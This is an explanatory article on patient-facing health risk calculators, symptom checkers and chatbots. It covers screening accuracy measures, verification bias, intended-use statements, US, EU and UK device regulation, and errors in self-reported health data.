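# Patient-facing health risk tools as an aid to screening: data-entry errors, delayed care and clinician oversight

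## What a screening result says and how its accuracy is measured

Patient-facing health risk tools are websites, apps and chatbots that use details people enter about themselves to estimate their risk or advise them whether to seek care. Examples include a diabetes risk calculator on a charity's website, a health service's symptom checker and, in practice, a general-purpose chatbot when someone types in a list of symptoms. Makers usually offer these tools as supplementary aids, which means that the result should add to a clinical assessment, not replace it. But someone who reads "low risk" may never seek that assessment. Whether that is sensible depends on how accurate the tool is and, just as much, on how likely the person was to be ill before using it.

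### Screening, triage and diagnosis

Screening means looking among apparently healthy people for those with a raised chance of a condition, in order to offer them further assessment. The British government's guide *NHS screening explained* compares it to a sieve. Most people pass through, and the screening provider offers further investigation to those who remain. WHO's *Screening programmes* (2020) uses the same comparison and calls screening a rough sorting process that gives a probability, never certainty. Wilson and Jungner, whose 1968 publication for WHO began the modern era of screening, had already written that a screening test is "not intended to be diagnostic" and that people with positive or suspicious findings must go to a physician.

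Diagnosis establishes whether a particular person has the condition. It often requires a biopsy, a scan or a laboratory test, which would be hard to justify for everyone. Screening tests are typically cheaper, quicker, less invasive and less dangerous, as *Sensitivity, Specificity, and Predictive Values* notes. Triage sorts people who already have a complaint by how urgently they need care, and it can do so without diagnosing them.

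WHO uses "screening" only for testing people without symptoms, and "early diagnosis" for efforts to detect a condition quickly in people who have symptoms. This distinction is hard to maintain online. A calculator's intended use (the maker's statement of who should use it, and for what decision) may be limited to healthy adults over 40, but anyone can fill it in on an open web page, including a man who has been losing weight for two months. He may well be more likely to look for it than someone without symptoms.

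### From entry to action

The simplest tools are points scores, which add up points for factors such as age and smoking. A risk equation weights these factors more finely and converts the total into a probability. Some equations estimate the chance that a person has a condition now, and others estimate the chance of developing it over the coming years. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) calls these diagnostic and prognostic models, respectively. The label "diagnostic" can be misleading because the output is only a probability.

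A rule-based symptom checker works through branching questions that its designers wrote in advance. NHS Pathways' *How it works* describes one such system, in which linked question trees start with life-threatening problems and move on to less urgent ones. A chatbot built on a large language model (LLM), an AI model that takes and produces free text, need not follow a question tree. The user describes the problem in their own words, and the model generates a reply, perhaps after some follow-up questions.

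Suppose a woman of 61 has had a cough for a month and has recently become short of breath. She uses NHS 111 online, a triage service for people in England. According to the NHS, the service has about 120 topics and handles one symptom at a time, so she has to pick the one that bothers her most, and she chooses the cough. Her breathlessness will now affect the result only if a question about it comes up, and a mistake in any answer could send her down another branch. At the end she gets a "disposition", the term used in *A multimethod study of NHS 111 online* (2023), rather than a diagnosis. It might be self-care advice, a call back from a clinician or a referral.

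If the service advises a patient to contact her GP, it cannot make the appointment for her. She has to decide that the call is worth making and ring the surgery herself. The accuracy measures below cover the process only up to the advice on her screen.

### From a risk to a flag

A score or equation produces a number before it produces advice, and that number can be good or bad in two separate ways.

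Discrimination is how well the tool ranks people who have or will develop the condition above those who do not. The usual measure is the C-statistic. Each person with the condition is paired with each person without it, and the C-statistic is the share of pairs in which the tool gave the higher risk to the person with the condition. Random guessing would score 0.5 and perfect ranking 1. Van Calster and colleagues tested a model that estimates the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant, and it scored 0.91 in 894 women. They point out that dividing every risk by 100 would not change the score, because the women would stay in the same order. But a woman who almost certainly had cancer would then see a risk below 1%.

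Calibration is how closely the predicted risks match what happens. If a tool gives a thousand people a risk of 10%, about a hundred of them should turn out to have the condition. Calibration arguably matters more than discrimination to somebody using a tool at home, since she sees only her own risk and has nobody to rank herself against. *Calibration*, a paper on predictive analytics, reports that studies assess calibration far less often than discrimination, and a 2026 review of risk models in heart surgery, *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice*, still names it as the measure that machine-learning studies omit most often. A chatbot that answers in prose may give no number at all, in which case testers can't assess its calibration and can only classify the advice as right or wrong.

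A tool needs a cut-off to turn a number into advice. The cut-off is the predicted risk or score at which the advice changes. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016) reports that national guidance in England and Wales set the cut-off for offering statins at a 10% risk of cardiovascular disease over ten years. People at 9.8% and 10.2% have practically the same risk but fall on different sides of that cut-off.

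Once a cut-off is set, the tool either flags a person or does not, which allows two more measures of accuracy. Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition whom the tool flags. Specificity is the share of people without it whom the tool does not flag. Moving the cut-off raises one and lowers the other. *Understanding False Negative in Prenatal Testing* gives an example in which the typical cut-off catches about 90% of affected pregnancies and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. A cut-off low enough to catch nearly all affected pregnancies would flag almost 70% of everyone tested.

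### The same tool in two groups

Sensitivity and specificity describe how often a tool is right about people whose condition is already known. A user knows her result but not whether she has the condition, so she needs the predictive value, which is the chance that a flagged person has the condition (positive predictive value) or that an unflagged person does not (negative predictive value). Predictive value depends heavily on how common the condition is among the people using the tool.

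Suppose two groups of 1,000 people use a hypothetical tool with 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity. One group has no symptoms, and 5% of its members have the condition. The other group has symptoms, and 30% of its members have the condition.

| | Without symptoms | With symptoms |
|---|---|---|
| People who have the condition | 50 | 300 |
| Cases the tool finds | 40 | 240 |
| Cases the tool misses | 10 | 60 |
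| Healthy people it wrongly flags | 190 | 140 |
| Healthy people it does not flag | 760 | 560 |
| Flagged people who have the condition | 40 of 230 (17%) | 240 of 380 (63%) |
| Unflagged people who do not have it | 760 of 770 (98.7%) | 560 of 620 (90.3%) |

Among people without symptoms, a low-risk result is right 98.7% of the time, but 95% of this group were healthy to begin with. Among people with symptoms, almost one in ten of those given a low-risk result is ill, even though the tool and cut-off are the same and the wording on the screen may well be too.

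The tool leaves 20% of ill people and 80% of healthy people unflagged, so a low-risk result cuts anyone's odds of having the condition to a quarter of what they were. The remaining chance is tiny if the original chance was small, but it can still justify a doctor's time if the original chance was large. A low-risk result is therefore less reassuring for people who already have symptoms, who most need to know whether they are ill. A high-risk result doesn't establish a diagnosis either, because five in six of the flagged people without symptoms are healthy, as are more than a third of those with symptoms.

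In a tuberculosis screening campaign in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh, people flagged by the screening software were far more likely to have the disease if they also had symptoms. *Prospective field deployment of Swaasa® AI for community-based screening of tuberculosis* (Nammi, Sripada and colleagues, 2026) reports on the software, which combines recorded coughs with answers to questions about symptoms. Some of the researchers work for the company that makes it. Health workers took the software from house to house and screened 7,879 people. It flagged 780, all of whom had a confirmatory test, and 11 had tuberculosis. Of the 23 flagged people with symptoms, 7 had the disease, compared with 4 of the other 757, or about one in 190. The proportion among people with symptoms is very uncertain because there were only 23 of them (the 95% confidence interval runs from 13% to 53%), but even 13%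 is far above one in 190.

### When accuracy figures do not carry over

The two-group example holds sensitivity and specificity at 80% throughout, but a real tool's figures may differ between groups. Errors cluster among people close to the dividing line between having a condition and not having it, so a tool's accuracy depends on how many such people are in the group. Usher-Smith and colleagues call this the spectrum effect. In their illustration, a family doctor is considering a test for bacterial infection. One report compared patients from a hospital ear, nose and throat clinic with controls from the orthopaedic clinic, two groups that are easy to tell apart, and found sensitivity and specificity of 97%. Another tested the general population and found a sensitivity of 72% and a specificity of 92%. If 10% of the doctor's patients have a bacterial infection, a positive result would be right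 78% of the time based on the first report's figures and 50% of the time based on the second's.

In *Variation in sensitivity and specificity of diverse diagnostic tests across health-care settings*, Vijfschagt, Burger and colleagues (2025) examined 156 studies of 13 tests and found no universal pattern in how sensitivity differs before and after patients are referred to a specialist. Theory suggests that it should be higher after referral, because those patients' illness is more pronounced. But for all seven of the signs and symptoms they examined, sensitivity was higher before referral, by as much as 30 percentage points, although the confidence intervals overlapped for all but one. For ultrasound of the sinuses, sensitivity was 22 points lower before referral.

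The share of people flagged by a self-completed questionnaire also depends on the cut-offs used. *Lessons learned from applying established cut-off values of questionnaires* applied two published sets of cut-offs to ordinary primary care patients, using two questionnaires for somatic symptom disorder (bodily symptoms with excessive worry or distress). Both sets came from settings where the disorder is common. One set flagged 9% of the patients and the other flagged 23%.

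The Indian campaign may show the same problem. The maker's earlier studies put the software's specificity for tuberculosis at 65%. At that rate, it would have wrongly flagged about 2,750 of the people screened, but it flagged only 780 in total. The team may have set a stricter cut-off, which the software allows, or the villagers may have differed from the earlier patients. Either way, the published figure would have been a poor guide to the number of referrals.

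Even if the tool's accuracy differs between the two groups, a low-risk result is probably still less reassuring for people with symptoms than for people without them. For it to be equally reassuring, the hypothetical tool would have to catch about 97.5% of cases in the group with symptoms instead of 80%, with specificity unchanged. Shifts in sensitivity that large do occur, but it isn't safe to assume one, especially an increase.

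### The cases nobody looked for

The Andhra Pradesh study did not systematically check whether the 7,099 people who were not flagged had tuberculosis. Some of them may have had it, so Nammi and colleagues decline to calculate sensitivity or specificity. This problem is called verification bias, the distortion that arises when only some people, usually those the tool flags, get a proper check for the condition. Screening is especially prone to it. For example, doctors recommend a prostate biopsy to men whose PSA, a protein in the blood, is above some level such as 4 ng/ml. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* notes that doctors therefore know little about how many men below that level have cancer.

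Checking only some of the unflagged people can greatly distort both sensitivity and specificity. In the example of 1,000 people without symptoms, if researchers checked all 230 flagged people but only one in ten of the 770 others, they would expect to find 1 of the 10 missed cases and 76 of the 760 healthy people. If they counted only the people they checked, sensitivity would appear to be 98% (40 in 41) and specificity 29% (76 in 266), although both are actually 80%. *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies* describes the same general pattern, in which leaving out unchecked people makes sensitivity look too high and specificity too low.

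The remedy is to check a random sample of the unflagged people and allow for the sampling in the analysis. *Operational performance of the 2023 World Heart Federation screening criteria* used this method in children screened for rheumatic heart disease. Every child who screened positive had a full heart scan, as did a random sample of those who screened negative, and a statistical model estimated the disease status of the rest. The sample has to be large. In the example above, the estimate of sensitivity depends on a single missed case. If the sample had happened to include no missed cases, the corrected sensitivity would be 100%, and with two it would be 67%.

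## Deciding what the tool is for and which rules apply

A maker has to decide who should use a tool, and for what, before measuring its accuracy, because the same low-risk result can be reassuring in one group and misleading in another. The intended-use statement records that decision. It also strongly influences which laws apply, since regulators in the United States, the EU and Britain all consider the purpose a maker gives its software.

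### Four roles for one questionnaire

A short questionnaire can estimate a person's chance of type 2 diabetes from age, weight, family history and a few other details. A clinic could use it in place of a blood test, to decide who gets one, or alongside one, for instance to find people whose blood sugar is normal now but whose long-term risk is high. Patients could also fill it in before an appointment so that the doctor starts with the answers. The maker would need different evidence for each of these four uses, even if the questions were identical.

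| Role | What follows a low-risk result | What the maker needs to show |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing the blood test | No blood test | Accuracy about as good as the blood test's, in people who had both |
| Deciding who gets the blood test | No blood test for now | How many cases the low-risk group contains, from checking at least a random sample of it |
| Adding to the blood test | The blood test goes ahead | What the questionnaire finds that the blood test does not, and how many extra false alarms it causes |
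| Preparing for a visit | The visit goes ahead | That the answers are accurate and help the clinician, and that people still attend |

The hypothetical tool from the previous section shows how much the role matters. Among 1,000 people without symptoms, it found 40 cases, missed 10 and wrongly flagged 190 people. As a replacement for the blood test it would be useless, because those 190 people would believe they had diabetes. As a way of deciding who gets a blood test it might be quite good. If none of the 1,000 would otherwise have been tested, testing the people it flags finds 40 cases that nobody was looking for. If all of them were due a test anyway, the tool avoids 770 tests but misses 10 cases. A maker who claims that the tool helps decide who gets tested therefore has to compare it with current practice.

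The maker of a tool on an open web page can't ensure that its users see a doctor. A maker with thin evidence may still be tempted to claim that the tool is for preparing for a visit, because that looks like the safest role. But if a man cancels his appointment after a low-risk result, the tool has in effect been used to decide whether he sees a doctor, and its maker has no evidence that it is safe for that use.

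A Swedish randomized trial provides good evidence for AI as an aid to radiologists, but very little about questionnaires that people fill in at home. Gommers and colleagues reported the trial, which tested AI-supported mammography in about 106,000 women, in *The Lancet* in January 2026. Radiologists using AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for two radiologists without it, and raised no more false alarms. Cancers that came to light between screenings were 12% less common with AI, a difference that could be due to chance. The trial had protections that a home questionnaire lacks, because professionals took the images, every woman had already come in for screening, and radiologists stayed in the process.

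### A weak statement and a sound one

Here is the kind of statement that a maker might write for the diabetes questionnaire:

> This app uses AI to help you understand your diabetes risk in under two minutes. It is for information only and is not a diagnosis.

Anyone could use the tool, including a pregnant woman, a man who already takes insulin, or a 15-year-old boy with thirst and weight loss, who may have type 1 diabetes and need care the same day. "Diabetes risk" could mean the chance of having the disease now or of developing it by some unstated date. The tool gives no instructions on whether to measure or estimate weight, or on what to do with the result.

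A sounder version is longer:

> The maker intends this tool for adults aged 40 to 74 in England who have no diagnosis of diabetes. It estimates their chance of developing type 2 diabetes within ten years and helps them decide whether to ask their GP practice for a blood test. It is not for people who are pregnant, take medicine to lower their blood sugar, or have unusual thirst, frequent urination or unexplained weight loss. The tool asks about these first and, if any apply, stops without giving a risk and shows the right route to care, which for the symptoms is urgent medical advice. Users enter their age, sex and family history, weigh themselves and measure their waist on the day, and copy the names of their medicines from the packaging. The tool then shows the risk as a percentage. If the risk is at or above the cut-off, it advises the user to book a blood test within four weeks. If the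 risk is below the cut-off, it advises them to keep any appointment already made, repeat the questionnaire in three years and contact the practice if symptoms begin. If a measurement is missing or impossible, it gives no percentage and suggests having the measurement taken at a pharmacy or GP practice.

The ages and intervals are illustrations, and a real maker would have to justify them from the data behind the equation and from local guidelines. The essential feature is that every user gets an instruction, including those who get no percentage. The symptom questions come first because an exclusion in the small print won't stop people with symptoms from using the tool.

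The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, offers a usable checklist in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). It recommends that makers state the software's purpose, intended user and patient population, and describe how they developed and tested the algorithm. It also recommends that they list the inputs, with plain-language instructions on how to obtain them and how good the data must be, and that the output identify missing or unexpected values. FDA wrote this for software that clinicians use, but patients at home need the input instructions at least as much.

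One of FDA's examples shows that naming the user and population is not enough. The developers of hypothetical software that suggests follow-up after a mammogram trained it on 100,000 cases from 10 clinical sites, and they clearly identify its purpose, user and population. But they don't adequately disclose which details the software takes from the patient's record or which variables drove a given recommendation, so a clinician can't check its advice.

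### Why US law treats patient software as a device

In US law a device is, among other things, a product intended for use in diagnosing, curing, mitigating, treating or preventing disease. Software can be a device. In 2016 Congress took some decision-support software out of the definition, provided that it meets all four of these criteria:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, or a signal or pattern from a laboratory test or sensor. A single blood glucose result is acceptable, but FDA counts the repeated readings of a continuous glucose monitor as a pattern. The cough software from the Andhra Pradesh tuberculosis campaign would probably fail here, because FDA gives the analysis of recorded coughs as an example of a device function.
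2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's symptoms and test results or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health care professional.
4. It enables that professional to review the basis for the recommendations independently, and so not to rely primarily on them. Software for urgent decisions fails, because there is too little time for a review and people under time pressure are more prone to automation bias (accepting a machine's output when other information should have led elsewhere).

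A diabetes questionnaire can easily meet the first two criteria, but it fails the third if its advice goes to the patient. FDA states that software that makes recommendations to patients or caregivers meets the definition of a device. Its examples include a calculator that helps people with diabetes work out an insulin dose. Publishing the equation doesn't exempt the tool, because the exclusion requires a professional between the output and the patient.

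The tool's role therefore affects the law as well as the evidence. If patients fill in the questionnaire in the waiting room and only the doctor sees the result, along with the answers and the reasoning behind it, the tool could qualify for the exclusion. If the patient's phone also shows a recommendation, the product has two functions, and the one for the patient is a device. FDA assesses that function under a separate policy for products that combine device and non-device functions.

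### Devices that FDA leaves alone

A tool can be a device without having to go through FDA review. Under FDA's *Policy for Device Software Functions and Mobile Medical Applications* (2022), the agency concentrates on software that could put patients at risk if it failed to work as intended. For much of the rest it uses "enforcement discretion", meaning the software may be a device but FDA does not intend to enforce the requirements for now.

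FDA's list of examples includes three that cover many patient-facing tools:

- software that uses details such as age, sex and behavioural risk factors to give screening or preventive recommendations from "well-known and established authorities";
- software that uses a checklist of common signs and symptoms to list possible conditions and advise when to consult a professional;
- software that takes users through a questionnaire about symptoms and recommends a type of health care facility.

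The sounder diabetes statement seems to fit the first example if its advice comes from a national guideline. A company that invented its own cut-off, or trained its own model on purchased records, would have a weaker case. An LLM chatbot is harder to classify because it may give a list of possible conditions, but it works from free text without a checklist. FDA says its list of examples is not exhaustive, so there is room to argue either way.

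FDA has not yet settled how to treat such chatbots. On 18 August 2026 it published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, which it describes as neither draft nor final guidance. The paper would judge risk on two scales: how independently the software acts, from giving information to acting without supervision, and how much harm could follow if someone relied on a wrong output (Lenz, 2026, *Regulating a Moving Target*). Functions for patients may need stronger controls because lay users are less able to spot errors, according to *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (Applied Clinical Trials, 2026). Comments closed on 19 October, and *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reports that FDA received hundreds. Anyone releasing an LLM symptom checker in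 the United States now would be wise to ask FDA directly which rules apply.

### What changed in January 2026

FDA revised two guidance documents on 6 January 2026, and headlines about deregulation could easily mislead the maker of a patient-facing tool. FDA reissued the first document, on decision support, with a minor correction on 29 January. Under the 2022 version, software that gave a clinician a single specific output, such as a risk score for one disease, was a device that FDA expected to oversee. FDA still considers such software to fail the third criterion, but does not intend to enforce the requirements if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets all the other conditions.

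Its first example is software that predicts cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test, for a clinician to consider. The same software would remain under FDA oversight if it predicted an event in the next 24 hours or used genetic variants with no established relevance. The other conditions include having a professional as the user, so the new leniency doesn't cover someone who puts the same equation on a public website, and that maker still depends on the older list.

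Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) denies that the change is a fundamental deregulatory shift, whereas Sheppard Mullin's *"Deregulation" on the Menu* (2026) calls the month's activity a significant one. Covington's reading seems closer to the text for patient-facing tools. Sheppard Mullin also reports that FDA withdrew its guidance on the clinical evaluation of software devices on 7 January. The decision-support guidance reissued three weeks later still lists that document among the policies for patient software and links to the international regulators' copy.

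The second revision concerned general wellness products, which FDA leaves alone if they are low risk and promote only a healthy lifestyle. *General Wellness* (2026) extends this policy to some non-invasive sensors that estimate values such as blood pressure, as long as the maker intends the values only for wellness. The product may notify users that an evaluation by a professional could be helpful, but the notification must not name a disease, call the reading abnormal or include a clinical threshold.

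Under FDA's general wellness guidance, an app may track activity and promote good sleep habits which, "as part of a healthy lifestyle, may help reduce the risk" of type 2 diabetes. This is close to FDA's own example. An app that tells a particular user that his risk of diabetes is high and that he should have a blood test is screening him, and the guidance excludes products intended for screening. The guidance is less clear about whether an app may name a disease. One passage rules out any reference to specific diseases in the user interface, although several of FDA's approved examples name one. That passage follows the new rules on sensors and may apply only to them. Covington's *FDA Issues Revised Guidance on General Wellness Products* (2026) also warns of ambiguities that could be hard to handle in practice. None of these ambiguities would bring a tool that openly offers to screen for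 diabetes within the guidance.

### The EU and the UK

The EU has no equivalent of the FDA's list, and its rules are likely to be stricter for the same questionnaire. *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017) governs medical devices, and its definition of a device covers predicting a disease as well as diagnosing one. Classes run from I, the lowest risk, through IIa and IIb to III. Rule 11 puts software in class IIa if it provides information used for decisions about diagnosis or treatment. The class rises to IIb if such a decision could cause a serious deterioration in someone's health, and to III if it could cause death or irreversible harm.

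A tool that tells people whether to have a diabetes test arguably belongs in class IIa. A symptom checker that might tell someone having a heart attack to stay at home could belong in a higher class. An independent organisation, called a notified body, has to assess devices in class IIa and above, whereas makers of most class I software can declare their own compliance.

The device's class also affects whether the EU AI Act's additional duties for "high-risk" AI apply. AI that is itself a medical device, or a safety component of one, is high-risk if the device needs third-party assessment. A class IIa diabetes tool built on machine learning would therefore be high-risk. A simple points score might not count as AI under the Act, whose definition requires a system to infer how to produce its outputs.

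In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, so many older summaries now give the wrong dates. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* reflects the change.

| Date | What starts to apply | Tools it may affect |
|---|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency rules, including telling people that they are dealing with AI unless this is obvious | Health chatbots |
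| 2 December 2026 | End of the grace period for marking AI-generated content, for systems already on the market before August | Existing chatbots that generate text |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III | Emergency patient triage |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in products covered by Annex I | Medical devices that need third-party assessment |

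If a tool is already on the market when its high-risk duties begin, they apply only if its maker later changes the design significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not their design changes. The European Union also lets the Commission limit duties that duplicate equally protective rules in product law, and requires guidelines by 1 August 2027 on avoiding duplication.

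Medical devices could still move out of this part of the Act. In December 2025, the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) set out a wider revision of device law. CPME (2026), which represents European doctors, quotes the clause that would transfer medical devices to Section B of Annex I. For most purposes, the Act does not apply directly to Section B products, and product law is meant to take over the Act's requirements in time. The July regulation moved only machinery to Section B, so medical devices remained in Section A. A maker planning for 2028 has reason to follow the separate December proposal.

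The AI Act does not apply in Great Britain, where the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) enforces the Medical Devices Regulations 2002. Under these regulations, software is a device if its maker intends it for a medical purpose. The device classes come from a 1993 EU directive, which has generally left stand-alone software in class I. The MHRA plans to move more software into higher classes, so a maker should confirm the class with the agency before release. Because Northern Ireland follows EU device law, a tool for the whole UK has to satisfy both systems.

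A clinic that puts a general-purpose chatbot on its website as a symptom checker may take on the legal duties of a maker, because the clinic has given the chatbot a medical purpose. The developer may never have offered it for medical use.

### The line "not a diagnosis"

The weak statement ended with a disclaimer that is true of any risk estimate and has little legal effect. The US definition of a device includes products for preventing disease, and the EU definition includes products for predicting it, so a tool that doesn't diagnose anyone can still be a device. Labelling the tool "for information only" also doesn't help much when the information is advice to have a blood test.

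Under its wellness policy, FDA also considers a product's advertising, user interface and software functions when judging its purpose, and expects them all to stay within the stated use. In one of its examples, a wearable that estimates lactate and haemoglobin qualifies. The maker disclaims any use in diagnosis, but also advertises the product to elite athletes, limits it to exercise and has validated the values. FDA adds that a similar device that measures blood pressure would fall outside the policy if any claim implied clinical use. EU law likewise bases the intended purpose on promotional material as well as the label and instructions.

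A maker can contradict its own disclaimer without noticing. For example, it might advertise the tool with the question "Could you have diabetes?", claim clinical accuracy on the home page, and show the result beside a green tick with a button marked "Done". The only caution the user then sees is the disclaimer, in a grey line at the bottom of the screen.

Neither of FDA's January guidance documents cites any research on whether users read the disclaimer or act differently because of it, so a maker who counts it as a safety measure is relying on an assumption. The maker could test this fairly easily by taking users who already have an appointment, showing them the same low-risk result with or without the disclaimer at random, and comparing how many in each group keep the appointment. Asking users whether they remember the disclaimer would show only whether they had read it.

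There is some reason to expect a "not a diagnosis" disclaimer to have a small effect. A woman who has had a cough for a month wants to know whether to ring the surgery, not necessarily whether the website has diagnosed her, and the disclaimer doesn't help her decide.

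## Collecting health details from users: common errors and checks

The sounder diabetes statement told users to weigh themselves, measure their waist on the day and copy the names of their medicines from the packaging. Many people will do none of this and will instead enter what they remember or what seems about right, and the tool will calculate their risk as if those entries were accurate. A form can catch some of the resulting errors, such as a mistyped digit, but it can't supply a blood pressure reading that was never taken.

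### Height, weight and waist

People report their height and weight fairly accurately. Norton, Thomas and colleagues (2018), in *Agreement between pre-exercise screening questionnaires completed online versus face-to-face*, recruited 94 adults through a fitness centre and a sports club in Australia. The participants filled in a health questionnaire online, and a researcher interviewed and measured them the next day. On average, they had overstated their height by 0.7 cm and understated their weight by half a kilogram. Individual entries were typically off by two or three centimetres and a couple of kilograms.

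Errors of that size can still move people across a cutoff. Eight participants had a body mass index (BMI) of 30 or more, the usual definition of obesity, based on their online entries, compared with 12 based on measured height and weight. The participants were also interested in exercise and knew that someone would weigh them the next day, so entries from the general public may well be less accurate.

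Waist circumference is harder to collect accurately. Norton and colleagues measured it but did not ask participants to report it, so their study can't show how well people know their own. Some users probably enter their trouser size, which is a label rather than a measurement and is often in inches. The form should show where to place the tape measure and accept centimetres or inches.

### Blood pressure and cholesterol

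The most common problem with the total cholesterol and systolic (upper) blood pressure fields is that people have nothing to enter. Between 2006 and 2010, 373,085 people used HeartAware, an online questionnaire about heart risk that American hospitals offered to the public. Dickerson, McNeal and colleagues (2014), in *Can an Internet-Based Health Risk Assessment Highlight Problems of Heart Disease*, found that 49% of users left total cholesterol blank and 29% left systolic blood pressure blank.

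Many users of an Australian heart age calculator did not know their blood pressure or cholesterol. The calculator gives a "heart age", which is higher than the user's real age if their risk factors are worse than an ideal set. *Experiences of a National Web-Based Heart Age Calculator for Cardiovascular Disease Prevention* (Bonner, Raffoul and colleagues, 2020) reports that 49% of its 361,044 users knew their blood pressure and 16% knew their cholesterol. Among users who gave an email address to get a fuller report, the figures were 67% and 41%. A maker who tests a form on keen volunteers will therefore overestimate how many people can complete it.

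When people do enter a number, it may not match a fresh measurement. The hospitals gave 22,346 HeartAware users a free clinical check, and Dickerson and colleagues had complete self-reported and clinical values for 5,951 people with no history of heart disease or stroke. Of these, 12.7% had entered a systolic pressure of 140 or more, but 21.6% had a pressure that high when the clinics measured it. This is a systematic error, meaning it tends in one direction. Some people may have remembered their better readings, while others may have been nervous in the clinic or had higher blood pressure than at their last check.

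The errors in cholesterol entries were different because many were random, with some entries too high and others too low. The group totals were therefore close to correct even though many individual entries were wrong. By their own entries, 12.1% of people had high cholesterol (240 mg/dL or more), compared with 12.4% by the clinic's test, but these were often not the same people. Agreement on the cholesterol band had a kappa of 0.56 for men and 0.59 for women, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

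The hospitals chose whom to check and apparently favoured people whose entries showed two or more risk factors. Someone who had wrongly entered a healthy blood pressure was less likely to get a check, so the comparison may understate how common such errors are.

### Wrong answers and missing diagnoses

Many forms avoid numbers and ask whether the user has high blood pressure. Peterson, Jacobs and colleagues (2016), in *Characterising the extent of misreporting of high blood pressure, high cholesterol*, tested this kind of question on 7,269 adults from the 2011–12 Australian Health Survey. Interviewers asked whether a doctor or nurse had ever told them that they had the condition, and whether it was current. They also measured blood pressure, and the participants gave a fasting blood sample. Out of every 1,000 people, the results for blood pressure were roughly these:

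| | Measured high | Not measured high |
|---|---|---|
| Reported a diagnosis | 76 | 98 |
| Did not report one | 164 | 663 |

Peterson and colleagues call the 164 "underreporters". They made up 16.4% of all respondents and 68% of those whose blood pressure was high on the day. For cholesterol, 33.2% of respondents under-reported, or 89% of those with a high result. Respondents were much more aware of diabetes, which 1.3% under-reported, or 29% of those with a high fasting blood sugar.

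"Underreporting" is a slightly unfair word here, because the interviewers asked about a diagnosis, and someone whose blood pressure had never been measured could truthfully answer no. Others may have forgotten, or been told that their pressure was "on the high side" and not counted that as a diagnosis. A few may have preferred not to say. The survey can't separate these groups, but some evidence suggests that missing diagnoses account for a good part of the gap. Adults under 45 were the most likely to under-report both conditions, and Australian guidelines at the time recommended regular cholesterol tests only from age 45.

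A better question on the form may help users who have forgotten a diagnosis or misunderstood the wording, but users who have never had the relevant measurement need to have it taken. Screening tools are meant to find this second group.

The 98 people who reported high blood pressure but had a normal reading may also have been right, because tablets may have lowered their pressure. The survey had no information on treatment for the full sample, so Peterson and colleagues advise caution about this group. If a form asks only "Is your blood pressure high?", a treated patient may answer no, and the tool will then miss the diagnosis. The form should ask separately about the diagnosis, the latest reading and any treatment.

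### Diagnoses and medicines

People can fail to report even serious diagnoses. *A comparison between the self-report of chronic cardiovascular diseases* (Zeynalova, Worringen and colleagues, 2025), a Leipzig study, compared 1,784 people's answers to a postal questionnaire with their diagnoses in the records of two German health insurers. Participants reported 58% of the recorded strokes, 61% of the heart attacks, 65% of the cases of atrial fibrillation (an irregular heartbeat) and only 20% of the cases of heart failure.

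False reports were rare. Of the people with no stroke on file, over 99% said they had not had one, and 87% of those who reported a stroke had one on file. A yes to the stroke question is therefore good evidence, but the question would miss about four in ten recorded cases. Some of these "missed" diagnoses may be mistakes in the files, because insurers' codes can also be wrong. Heart failure had the highest share of both missed cases and unconfirmed reports, and only 56% of those who reported it had it on file. The name may be part of the problem, since a doctor may have talked about a weak heart or fluid on the lungs without using the term.

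Tack, Senff and colleagues, in *Reliability of self-reported risk factors for age-related brain disease*, used twenty years of American survey data to test how well simple questions identify people with a measured problem. They scored each question from 0 to 1 using a measure that combines sensitivity and positive predictive value. The question about whether people considered themselves overweight scored 0.81, and the one about a diabetes diagnosis scored 0.71. Questions about high blood pressure and kidney disease scored lower, at 0.56 and 0.25.

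No single question about high cholesterol scored above 0.31. Combining the question about a diagnosis with one about cholesterol-lowering medicine raised the score to 0.44, still poor but a large gain for one extra question. A medicines list can therefore help check the diagnoses. If a user enters a statin but reports never having had high cholesterol, the form can include a follow-up question about what the statin is for. The study did not examine how accurately people name their medicines, but copying the names from the packaging seems safer than relying on memory, because few patients can spell them.

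### Smoking, family history and the wish to look healthier

In the Australian exercise study, 99% of participants gave the same answer about smoking online and face to face, and 97% did so for family history of heart disease. But only three people said they smoked. Some participants may also have given the same false answer both times, since nobody ran a chemical test for nicotine or looked up the relatives' records.

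Privacy may help users report illness and symptoms. Norton and colleagues' participants answered yes more often online than to the interviewer on all seven compulsory questions about these. In *Exploring service users’ and healthcare professionals’ experience* (Forte, Grey and colleagues, 2025), some users of a digital health check in the London borough of Southwark said they liked not having to "confess" to anyone. But one clinician said that you can tell when a patient in front of you is not being wholly honest, which you can't do from a form. Both could be right, and the interviews don't show which effect is larger.

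Errors often come from the wording of the question. Someone who gave up cigarettes last month may truthfully answer no to "Do you smoke?", although Norton and colleagues counted anyone who had stopped within six months as a smoker in their questionnaire. To answer a question about family history, users need to know which relatives count, what conditions those relatives had and at what age. If the equation uses whether a parent had a heart attack before age 60, the form should ask exactly that.

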